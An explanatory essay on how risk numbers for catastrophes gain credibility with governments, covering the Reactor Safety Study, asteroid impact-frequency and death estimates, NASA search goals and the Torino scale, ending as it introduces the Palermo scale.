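# How numbers make catastrophic risks credible to governments: asteroids, pandemics and AI

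## What makes a risk number defensible

Governments have to prepare for some disasters that have never happened, or that last happened before anyone kept records. Risk estimates help them choose which ones to take seriously. An estimate gives a minister a reason to fund a telescope or a vaccine stockpile, and gives the press, the opposition and other governments something definite to dispute.

Asteroid risk estimates are much easier for governments to use than AI ones. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Space agencies had already agreed how to respond to a probability that high, and astronomers responded mainly by observing the asteroid further. AI researchers' published probabilities of catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than half, so an official who quotes one has to explain why she did not pick another.

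NASA's figure was defensible, meaning that officials could explain its method in public and independent experts could reproduce its result. A defensible estimate can still turn out wrong, but officials can explain where it came from, which they cannot do with a wild guess, even one that turns out right.

### Hazard, probability, severity

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as an asteroid, a virus or a dam above a town. Its frequency is how often the harmful event happens on average over a long period. Its probability is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, and its severity is the damage if it does, usually measured in deaths or money. Probability multiplied by severity gives the expected loss.

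Suppose a dam has a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance of failing in any one year, and a failure would kill 2,000 people. The expected loss is 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 deaths a year, although nearly every year would bring no deaths and a year with a failure would bring 2,000. Over fifty years, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. The dam's owner will quote the 0.2% and its opponents the 9.5%. Both are correct, so a probability means very little without a time period.

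"Risk" in technical writing usually means likelihood multiplied by severity. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) use it that way in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, which collects 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some estimates are for human extinction, some are for a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some don't state the severity. Two probabilities from such a list may therefore describe quite different events.

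A low probability can also stop being reassuring once it is multiplied by severity. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York switched on a new particle collider in 2000, physicists studied a speculative scenario in which the machine creates a particle that converts the whole Earth into exotic matter. One team calculated from astronomical observations that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population of about six billion and got 120 expected deaths. A second team's most cautious figure gave 60,000. Kent notes that both figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could well be zero. But the astronomical argument could offer only a bound, and he thought it was far too high. He estimated that consistency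 with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a risk no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year.

### Where a probability comes from

The most familiar source of a probability is a count of past cases. Researchers list the events, divide by the years on record and assume that the underlying rate has not changed. Beard and colleagues report that researchers have used this method for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear wars and several other hazards. The set of past cases used is called the reference class, and the choice of class strongly affects the result. The dam in the example above will look safer or more dangerous depending on whether the engineer counts all dams or only old earthen ones.

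When there are few or no past events to count, researchers use a model. They can fit a curve to the many small events and use it to estimate the chance of a huge one. Researchers have done this with deaths from influenza pandemics and from biological attacks, but the estimate depends on the shape of curve they assume, because there are no data for the largest events. They can also split an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents and multiply the probabilities of those steps. For an outbreak that starts in a laboratory, they would multiply the chance of an accident by the chance that an accident infects a worker and the chance that the worker starts an outbreak. A model deserves trust to the extent that its parts have matched what people could observe.

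A subjective probability expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not data or a model supports it. Such numbers can be respectable. As Beard and colleagues explain, the person starts with a prior belief, updates it using Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives, and owes others the reasons for the prior. People with very different priors will end up close together if there is plenty of evidence, but otherwise the prior determines the answer. The "doomsday argument", which philosophers use to estimate humanity's survival prospects from our position in human history alone, is an example of this problem. Depending on the version and its assumptions, it has produced a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years and a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century.

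Most published figures mix these sources, and a judgement is easily mistaken for a calculation. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. When Kent checked the wartime analysis, he found strong physical arguments against such a chain reaction, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested to him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

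### Why officials want numbers, and what numbers cost them

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and again in an essay 25 years later, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials reach for numbers when others doubt their judgement, rather than out of admiration for science. His main example is cost-benefit analysis, which American state engineers developed to justify canals and dams. The engineers had firm opinions about which projects were good and had long settled the rest by political negotiation. When public works expanded under the New Deal in the 1930s, critics and competitors challenged how they chose projects, and the engineers answered, somewhat reluctantly, that it was all a matter of calculation. Porter describes this as a story of "ineluctable distrust".

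Catastrophic risks invite doubt, and officials who raise them also face the "giggle factor", ridicule that deters them from discussing risks that sound like fiction. A published figure gives officials some protection.

In Porter's account, once the engineers had announced a standard, their opponents could hold them to it in public hearings and in court, so the engineers had to replace their makeshift calculations with formal ones. A number protects an official only while it withstands such challenges. Critics will challenge it on one of five points, and each point provides a test of whether the number is defensible.

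- A stated method. Can outsiders follow the steps from the evidence to the figure? Compton's three in a million fails here, whatever the true risk was.
- Agreement between independent estimators. Do separate teams get similar answers? Agreement is worth less if the teams shared their data or had seen each other's guesses.
- A rule for revising the figure. Does everyone know in advance what sort of evidence would move it? Without such a rule, every change looks like a retreat or a manipulation.
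- An outcome that people can check. A date passes and the asteroid hits or misses. Nobody can check a probability of extinction in this way, so the checking has to fall on smaller events, or on the estimators' record with other questions.
- An explanation the public can follow. Can an official say in a few sentences what the figure means, where it came from and how uncertain it is?

The collider dispute shows what can happen when there is no rule for revising a risk estimate. The second team's first draft called an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, the physicists tightened their calculation, removed the reassurance and said that they would not try to decide what bound was acceptable. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response. But as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments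 based on the original version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. He wanted acceptable limits agreed before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to research whether it met them.

The five tests mostly concern whether people should believe a number, but officials can believe a number and still ignore it. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific information is more likely to influence action when it is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Their 2002 working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, defines the three terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to the choices a decision maker faces, at the time she faces them. It is credible if she perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate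 if she perceives the process behind it as unbiased and fair to the interests of everyone concerned.

All of these depend on the audience, so a figure can be credible in Washington but not in Harare. Cash and colleagues observe that most people cannot assess the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Disagreement among experts damages credibility because opponents of a policy will publicise it. The paper also describes cases where credibility was not enough. Parties to the international biodiversity treaty largely ignored a Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they had not asked. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists. The goals also conflict, because involving politicians early makes the questions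 more relevant but can make the answers look political.

This evidence comes from fisheries, farming, water management and El Niño forecasts. In most of these fields, users could see within a season or two whether the scientists were right. The framework probably also applies to rarer disasters, such as one-off global catastrophes, but there scientists mostly can't earn credibility through a track record.

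### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s the American nuclear regulator published a risk estimate for a catastrophe that had never happened, and then had to withdraw it even though the method behind it was good.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents, partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits the industry's liability. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to a history from the American Nuclear Society, and one official at the Commission, Stephen Hanauer, wondered: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. It took sixty people, three years and about four million dollars. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by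 its document number, WASH-1400. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the older agency's regulatory work that January.)

Rasmussen could not have learned much by counting past accidents. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, the overheating accident that can release large amounts of radioactivity. That record was encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the true rate were one melt in every 67 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about one in twenty. So the team built a model. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the pump and valve failures and operator errors that could cause it, for which data did exist. The team calculated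 the probability of each path to a melt by multiplying the probabilities along it. It then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data, 140,000 combinations in all, to calculate deaths.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate about 300 times lower than the operating record alone could support. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. Most melts would kill nobody. The estimated chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million a year across all 100 plants, and the executive summary gave the same chance for a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000.

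That comparison was easier to follow than most in technical reports, but it was badly misleading. The meteor figure was a calculation, since no such impact had ever happened, so the summary was comparing two models. The reactor figure counted only deaths soon after the accident. A footnote disclosed this and explained that comparable long-term data did not exist for other disasters. The omission was large, since for accidents with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, the study's own figures imply fewer than ten early deaths and 170 latent cancers a year, most of them arising over a few decades. Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way. In its press release, the Commission called the study "objective and meaningful" and said that a person living near a reactor had one chance in five billion a year of dying in an accident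 there.

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Commission with misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in July 1977 it appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

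Their reasons included thin data, faulty statistics and common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire that burns both sets of cables, both fail together about one time in 1,000. No one could detect the difference from data on individual pumps. Other errors overstated the risk, because the model did not account for operators improvising their way out of trouble, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues had no way to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

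The Lewis Committee also called the Rasmussen study "inscrutable". The study stated its methods, but reviewers could not trace a calculation through it, which made proper peer review very hard. Rasmussen's team had also evaded some sound criticisms of the draft. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., set the committee's findings beside reviews from the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average risk figure was probably 12 times too pessimistic, but it agreed with the committee that the error bars were too small, in its estimate by a factor of 13.

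On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the estimate. Staff could use the figures to compare reactor designs or accident paths, allowing for the review group's criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. If they compared the overall results with other risks, they had to show how uncertain those results were.

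That distinction between ranking accidents and estimating their probability held up rather well. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission was neglecting what the study ranked as important: small leaks of coolant, routine disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, followed by a valve that stuck open and mistakes by the operators, melted part of a reactor core. The accident cast some doubt on the headline figure of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a melt in the few hundred reactor-years the industry had accumulated by then was only a few per cent, though a single accident cannot settle the true rate.

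When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of the successor study in 1989, covering five plants, it ordered a peer review because it considered the work's quality and credibility "of critical importance". The American Nuclear Society sponsored another review.

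## How often asteroids strike: impact-frequency estimates

Since the Reactor Safety Study compared nuclear accidents with meteor strikes, astronomers have estimated much more carefully how often such strikes happen. They express impact frequency as the average number of years between strikes by asteroids of a given size. For asteroids at least 140 metres across, most published estimates fall between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

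An impact frequency is fairly easy to defend because it rests on things astronomers can count. But people who wanted governments to search for asteroids usually converted it into deaths per year, which required a much less certain assumption about how large an asteroid must be for its impact to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody knows whether the answer is nearer one kilometre or four.

### Counting asteroids

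A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Astronomers estimate such an object's diameter from its brightness by assuming that its surface reflects about 14% of the sunlight that reaches it. The estimate can be quite inaccurate for unusual objects. For example, an asteroid that reflects only 5% is about 230 metres wide when the standard assumption gives 140.

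Surveys also miss objects, so astronomers have to estimate how many are left. One method uses repeat sightings. If most of the asteroids a telescope picks up by chance are already in the catalogue, there can't be many more to find. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council review of American asteroid searches, relied on an estimate of this kind by Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute. He put the number of near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometre at about 940, of which telescopes had already found nearly 85%.

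Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, a pattern astronomers describe with the power law N = 940 × D^−b, where N is the number of objects wider than D kilometres and b sets how fast that number rises as size falls. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 22,800 objects over 140 metres. Surveys had found 10,502 of them by mid-2023, and the paper divides that count by 46%, the average of three published estimates of the catalogue's completeness (38%, 47% and 55%). Combined with Harris's figure of 940 objects over 1 kilometre, the total implies a b of about 1.6 between 140 metres and 1 kilometre.

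Earlier NASA studies had fitted one such curve to all sizes. Harris's counts showed fewer objects between 100 metres and 1 kilometre than a single curve predicts. The National Research Council thought this might make impacts by objects of 50 to 500 metres two or three times rarer than NASA had estimated in 2003.

Lunar craters provide a check on impact rates that doesn't depend on telescope surveys. Erosion has erased nearly all of Earth's craters, but the Moon's dark lava plains preserve a record of impacts over about three billion years. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) bases its frequencies on lunar craters and reports that asteroid observations agree well with them for objects over 100 metres. The lunar record gives a long-term average, so applying it to the present means assuming that the rate has stayed roughly steady. Objects of 1 to 20 metres enter the atmosphere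 often enough for scientists to count the fireballs.

### From a count to a frequency

Astronomers then estimate how often an average object hits Earth by following many orbits, real or simulated, and counting how many lead to a collision. The National Research Council used a rate of 1.6 hits per billion years for each near-Earth object. For 940 objects over 1 kilometre, that gives one impact about every 665,000 years, which the Council rounded to 700,000.

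Both independent experts and students can reproduce this kind of calculation. Nugent and colleagues gave it to six undergraduates as a semester project. The students used a published model of the asteroid population to generate five million imaginary asteroids, then ran them through NASA's public orbit calculator for 150 simulated years. Three hit Earth, a rate of 4 hits per billion years for each object, or one impact about every 11,000 years for 22,800 objects. With one hit more or fewer, the answer would have been about 8,000 or 17,000 years. Standard statistics for a count of three give an even wider range, from roughly 4,000 to 50,000 years.

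The paper compares this result with seven earlier estimates for objects of about this size, going back to 1941. Two recent estimates, from 2021 and 2024, are both about 25,000 years, and one from 1958 is 22,000. The outliers are 2,000 years (1997) and 100,000 years (1941 and 2018). Nugent and colleagues conclude that the estimates have stayed roughly constant for 80 years. That slightly overstates the agreement, since the highest is fifty times the lowest, but all except the 1997 figure lie within a factor of ten of each other. The estimates aren't fully independent, because most of them draw on the same telescope surveys. The National Research Council's finding that the population models have predicted later discoveries rather well is stronger evidence, and nobody can test estimates of the probability of a reactor meltdown in this way.

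An asteroid's energy depends on its mass and the square of its speed. The Council assumed a speed of 20 kilometres a second and a density two and a half times that of water. For an asteroid 1 kilometre wide, those assumptions give about 60,000 megatons of TNT. The Council's own figure is 100,000, and it warns that its numbers are only very approximate averages:

| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average interval (years) | Type of event |
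|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1 | 200 | Airburst |
| 50 m | 10 | 2,000 | Local |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 | Regional |
| 300 m | 2,000 | 100,000 | Continental |
| 600 m | 20,000 | 200,000 | Just short of global catastrophe |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 | Possible global catastrophe |
| 5 km | 10 million | 30 million | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million | Mass extinction |

Intervals like these are of little help to an official who has to decide what to do in the next few years. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003), written for a workshop of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gave the chance of an impact per century instead: 0.02% for an object over 1 kilometre across, 0.2% for one over 300 metres and 40% for one over 30 metres. Even an object of 30 metres could kill many people if it exploded above a populated area.

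### From energy to deaths

Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, two planetary scientists and a psychologist who studies risk, estimated how many people an asteroid explosion would kill. They calibrated the blast damage on the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, which flattened a large area of forest. By their estimate, an explosion of Y megatons devastates about 10,000 × Y^(2/3) hectares. Assuming 0.2 people per hectare, it kills about 2,000 × Y^(2/3) people. An explosion of Tunguska's size would kill about 14,000 people on average, although most such explosions would happen over ocean or empty land and kill nobody.

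For a million-megaton impact, the formula gives 20 million deaths, but Morrison and colleagues did not use it at that size because the impact would probably also throw enough dust into the stratosphere to cool the planet and destroy crops. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of the world's population, and put the toll at 1.5 billion. The estimated death toll therefore jumps by a factor of 75 where a regional disaster becomes a global one, and the size of that jump depends on how they defined a global catastrophe.

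They placed the threshold at 500,000 megatons. Asteroid impacts at least that large should occur about once in 500,000 years, so dividing 1.5 billion deaths by 500,000 years gives an average of 3,000 deaths a year. They acknowledged that the threshold was uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

Harris gave a simpler version in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. In round numbers, an impact that kills a billion people happens once in a million years, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. Surveys had found the objects responsible for about 90% of that risk, and none of them would hit Earth in the next century or so, which left about 100 deaths a year. Harris also supplied the National Research Council's full calculation, which gave more than 1,000 deaths a year before the surveys and 91 after them.

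Boslough (2019) explains in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* that an asteroid is either on a collision course or it isn't, whether or not anyone has seen it. Astronomers assign an average collision rate to the objects they haven't found, because they don't know where those are. Once a survey finds one and astronomers establish that its orbit is safe, they remove it from this group, and the assessed risk falls. If the orbit might not be safe, they track the object and rate it separately. Everyone can see in advance what sort of evidence will change the figure, which was not true in the dispute over the Brookhaven collider.

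The estimate of 91 deaths depends heavily on the catastrophe threshold. The Council set it at a diameter of 1.5 kilometres and assumed that an impact of that size would kill 10% of humanity, rising to everyone at 10 kilometres. It knew of modelling that put the start of global damage at 2 to 3 kilometres, but like earlier groups it chose a lower figure to be cautious. Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who served on one of the Council's panels, thought the best estimate was 3 kilometres. He pointed out in *Minority Opinion* (Boslough, 2010), an appendix to the Council's report, that about half of the 91 deaths came from impacts above the assumed threshold. If he was right about the threshold, nearly all of those deaths drop out of the estimate, because surveys had already found every asteroid larger than 3 kilometres, although not every comet.

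Boslough therefore called 91 an upper bound. That is too strong, because some of the other assumptions may make the figure too low. The Council noted work by Boslough and a colleague suggesting that a smaller asteroid could have caused the damage at Tunguska. If so, such explosions happen every few hundred years rather than every 2,000. Harris had also lowered the number of deaths from asteroid-made tsunamis, and the Council said this reduction might not be warranted. Chapman told officials that estimates of the waves' height at the coast varied by a factor of ten either way. It is therefore hard to say whether 91 is too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues had the same difficulty with the probability of a core melt.

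### How the estimates became search goals

NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts in 1981, soon after scientists proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs, but never published its proceedings. A decade later, the House of Representatives asked the agency how to speed up the search for asteroids. In response, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the 1992 report of an international workshop, proposed a network of telescopes that would cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. Its chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* estimated a chance of very roughly 1 in 10,000 that an object large enough to destroy crops on a global scale will hit Earth during our lifetime.

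The astronomers Sagan and Ostro put the proposal, which needed six telescopes, to policy readers. They wrote that a large impact would probably kill more than a billion people, and that refining the estimates was well worth doing because it cost so little compared with many other things our civilisation does.

Chapman and Morrison published their own assessment in *Nature* in 1994, estimating the lifetime risk of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, roughly the same as the risk of dying in an air crash. This is consistent with the 1992 figure of 1 in 10,000, which was the chance of the impact happening, because most people would survive it. Ball repeated the comparison with air crashes in *Beware bolts from the blue*, telling readers of the *Independent* that they were as likely to die from a meteorite as in an aeroplane, and that the threat was much higher than from grizzly bears, fireworks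 or terrorist bombs.

The comparison with air crashes is easy to remember, but crash deaths are counted every year, whereas the impact figure came from a model and depended on the threshold. Morrison and colleagues gave a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 for different thresholds, which is wide enough to make an impact either much more or much less dangerous than flying. The comparison is also out of date. If 91 people die each year out of nearly 7 billion, each person's lifetime risk is about 1 in a million. Telescopes account for only part of that drop, because Harris started from about 1,000 deaths a year, not 3,000.

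Officials acted on these estimates. In 1994 a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find threatening asteroids, and in 1998 the agency set up a search programme at Congress's direction (Billings, 2015). Its goal was to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 kilometre by 2008. NASA based this size on the risk analysis. It explained that most of the hazard came from objects of about 2 kilometres or more, and that it had set the goal at 1 kilometre to be safe. Asteroids this large were also the easiest to find, because there were only about a thousand of them and they were the brightest. Surveys have since found more than 90% of them.

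By 2002 astronomers had found about 60% of the large near-Earth objects, according to Universe Today. With the search going well, NASA asked whether it should look for smaller ones. It appointed twelve scientists under Grant Stokes of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who reported in *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). They simulated impacts at random points on a map of the world's population, and three-quarters of the impacts killed nobody. After weighing the casualties that a new survey could prevent against its cost, they recommended finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across.

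The costs in such a study are fairly simple, but the benefits depend on the value placed on a life. Boslough's 2019 chapter cites Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who valued each life at several million dollars and said that reducing asteroid risk would be worth $1 billion a year. Boslough observes that governments often pay far less per life. In 2014 the European Union saved about 100,000 migrants in the Mediterranean for about $1,000 each, then reduced the funding. At that value per life, preventing all 91 asteroid deaths a year would justify a budget of $91,000.

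Congress accepted the recommendation in 2005, when it passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act. The act told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but Congress did not provide enough money. The New York Sun's *Could an Asteroid Kill Us All?* reported that in 2007 NASA told Congress the goal was technically feasible, but that the agency "cannot initiate a new program at this time" because of its budget. Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, replied that NASA had no credible plan. By mid-2023, three years after the deadline, surveys had found somewhere between 38% and 55% of the objects.

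So a defensible estimate was enough to get both targets adopted, but only the cheaper one was met. The risk figures may have weakened the case for the second search, because finding the large asteroids had removed most of the expected deaths and the smaller ones were harder to find. The National Research Council listed 91 deaths a year from asteroids, more than from shark attacks (3 to 7) but far fewer than from earthquakes (36,000) or malaria (1 million). It still supported the 140-metre search and described such work as insurance. People buy insurance against unlikely losses, but an official who had seen those figures might reasonably ask why asteroids should come first.

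### Objections to the death figures

Mellor (2010), in *Negotiating uncertainty*, argued that astronomers turned to quantitative risk assessments even where these were inapplicable or misleading. The deaths-per-year figure is open to this criticism. Like the dam's four deaths a year, it is an average that no actual year will resemble, and it is taken over a period much longer than recorded history. Boslough, who uses the figure himself, calls it "both flawed and confusing", but defends it because it is easy to estimate and counts every life equally, regardless of income or nationality.

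Mellor's objection has less force against impact frequencies, which astronomers can check against craters, fireballs and new discoveries. Even so, a sound frequency can mislead in a bad comparison. Nugent and colleagues report that an impact by an asteroid over 140 metres is more likely than being struck by lightning. On their figures, the chance of such an impact in an average lifetime is about 1 in 150, and the chance that lightning strikes a given American is about 1 in 16,000. But the first figure is for an impact anywhere on Earth, while the second is for a strike on one particular person. The paper explains this clearly, though a headline might not, and many people would conclude that an asteroid is more likely than lightning to kill them.

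Boslough's appendix was about an estimate that the National Research Council had left out of its report. The draft list of deaths had included the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change kills 150,000 people a year, but the steering committee removed it. According to Boslough, the committee said that a debate about climate change might distract from the report and that climate deaths were irrelevant to the asteroid threat. The published report says only that the committee did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons".

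Boslough thought it was wrong to remove data to avoid political controversy. He also thought climate change was the most relevant comparison on the list, because a large impact would kill mainly by changing the climate, and because both dangers threaten everyone on Earth and require international cooperation. He put the chance that one of the undiscovered asteroids over 1.5 kilometres hits Earth this century at 0.0005%, and the chance of a climate catastrophe, on similarly pessimistic assumptions, at more than 20%, or 40,000 times higher. This ratio should be treated with some caution, since the climate figures came from two conference presentations and depend on their own threshold, 4°C of warming.

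Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the steering committee, told Scientific American that he had worried about mixing actual statistics with figures based on assumptions, some of them shaky. He did not recall any discussion of human-caused climate change. Michael A'Hearn, a member of one of the panels, said there had been doubts about the predicted deaths and a separate worry about distraction. He would have cut the list further, leaving only discrete events with identifiable victims.

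These are reasonable standards for such a list, but the asteroid entry does not meet them either. Nobody has identified any of the 91 people. As Boslough replied, most victims of a large impact would die of starvation, exposure or violence, and their death certificates would not mention an asteroid. The climate estimate was arguably firmer, since it covered deaths already occurring from causes such as malaria, malnutrition and floods.

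Harris, whose calculation had produced the 91, agreed with much of the dissent. He said that publishing the dissent was important for due process, but regretted that it had drawn attention away from the report's main messages. He and Boslough had made the same comparison in a 2008 conference poster, judging climate change to be at least a thousand times greater a threat than asteroids. They wrote that asteroid researchers had nevertheless been "much more successful" at communicating their worst cases to policymakers.

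## Rating a single asteroid: the Torino and Palermo scales

An impact frequency describes asteroids in general. When astronomers find an asteroid that might hit Earth on a specific date, officials need its impact probability, the chance of a hit given the observations so far. Astronomers recalculate this probability whenever new observations arrive, and outsiders can easily mistake the changes for errors.

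Astronomers also publish ratings to help people interpret an asteroid's impact probability. The Torino scale, for the public, runs from 0 to 10. The Palermo scale, for specialists, compares a possible impact with the background risk from all asteroids of that size or larger. Space agencies use separate thresholds to decide when to warn governments, based on the probability of impact in percent and the asteroid's size in metres.

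### Why the probability often rises first

The best-documented case is 2024 YR4, the asteroid whose impact probability reached 3.1% in February 2025. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Monitoring systems at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS, an Italian service, soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025) reconstructed what happened next for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, using 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The estimated impact probability rose for seven weeks. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* reported that it then fell to 0.28% after two nights of observations. Four days later it was almost zero.

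| Date | Estimated probability of impact |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| About 6 February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

During these weeks astronomers came to know the asteroid's orbit more precisely, but the orbit itself did not change. After a few days of observations, they can predict an asteroid's position several years ahead only to within a very long range. If that range is a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with Earth somewhere on it and every position equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%, because Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide. If more observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. At 100,000 kilometres, the chance is about 13% if Earth is still on the line and zero if it is not.

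In reality, some positions are more likely than others, but the process is the same. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, the percentage of the asteroid's possible orbits that led to an impact grew until 19 February, when observations with a large telescope in Chile halved the probability of impact. Over the next few days, astronomers ruled out nearly all the remaining orbits that hit Earth.

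Astronomers who foresee a possible rise in an asteroid's impact probability don't publish the higher figure straight away, because the probability may also fall to zero and the current estimate already allows for both. On 22 January, when NASA's estimate was about 0.5%, Paul Chodas, who directs its Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, noted that the figure could reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". An estimate of 0.8%, for example, is consistent with an 80% chance that it will soon be 1% and a 20% chance that it will be zero. If the estimates are sound, then out of 100 asteroids that reach a probability of 1%, about one will hit, and no more than about ten will ever reach 10%.

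At the peak, NASA calculated a 3.1% chance of impact, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. Each has its own method, but they used the same observations and checked one another's choices about which to trust, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Analysts used some judgement in those choices, excluding measurements that relied on outdated star catalogues and giving less weight to those without error estimates. Japan's space agency used its own software and got similar, slightly lower results.

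### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the Torino scale. Two quantities determine an asteroid's level: the probability that it hits, and the energy it would release if it did. Astronomers plot one against the other on a chart with a region for each level. NASA publishes the official descriptions, which in short are:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
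|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No hazard: the chance is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of localised destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
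| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | An unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe this century |
| 8 | Red | Certain collision, localised destruction |
| 9 | Red | Certain collision, regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Certain collision, global catastrophe |

In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel defined "certain" as a probability above 99%. The levels don't rise evenly with danger. Under the official descriptions, an asteroid that can cause only localised destruction stays at level 3 whether its chance of hitting is 1% or 90%, then jumps to level 8 once a collision counts as certain.

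The scale also leaves out the time until the possible impact. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that the same possible impact gets the same level whether it is 90 days or 90 years away. Binzel knew this, and recommended that astronomers always report the level together with the date. The current descriptions of the levels partly address the problem. At levels 3 and 4, for instance, an asteroid merits the attention of public officials if it will arrive within a decade. The scale doesn't apply to possible impacts more than 100 years away.

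Because Torino ratings are whole numbers, similar estimates can also get different ratings. When the three monitoring systems first assessed 2024 YR4, their probabilities differed by less than 20%, but ESA and NEODyS rated it 1 and NASA rated it 0. The scale also gives a 0 to any impact below one megaton, however likely it is. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 would have rated 0 even if astronomers had predicted the impact with certainty. It was about 20 metres wide and exploded with an energy of about half a megaton, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

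Chesley and colleagues thought most of these simplifications made the scale better for the public. But they objected that specialists, who by 2002 were routinely finding possible impacts, could not use it to decide which asteroids to observe first.

### The Palermo scale

Chesley and colleagues therefore proposed a scale that specialists could calculate with a formula. They presented it at a conference in Palermo in 2001 and published it the following year:

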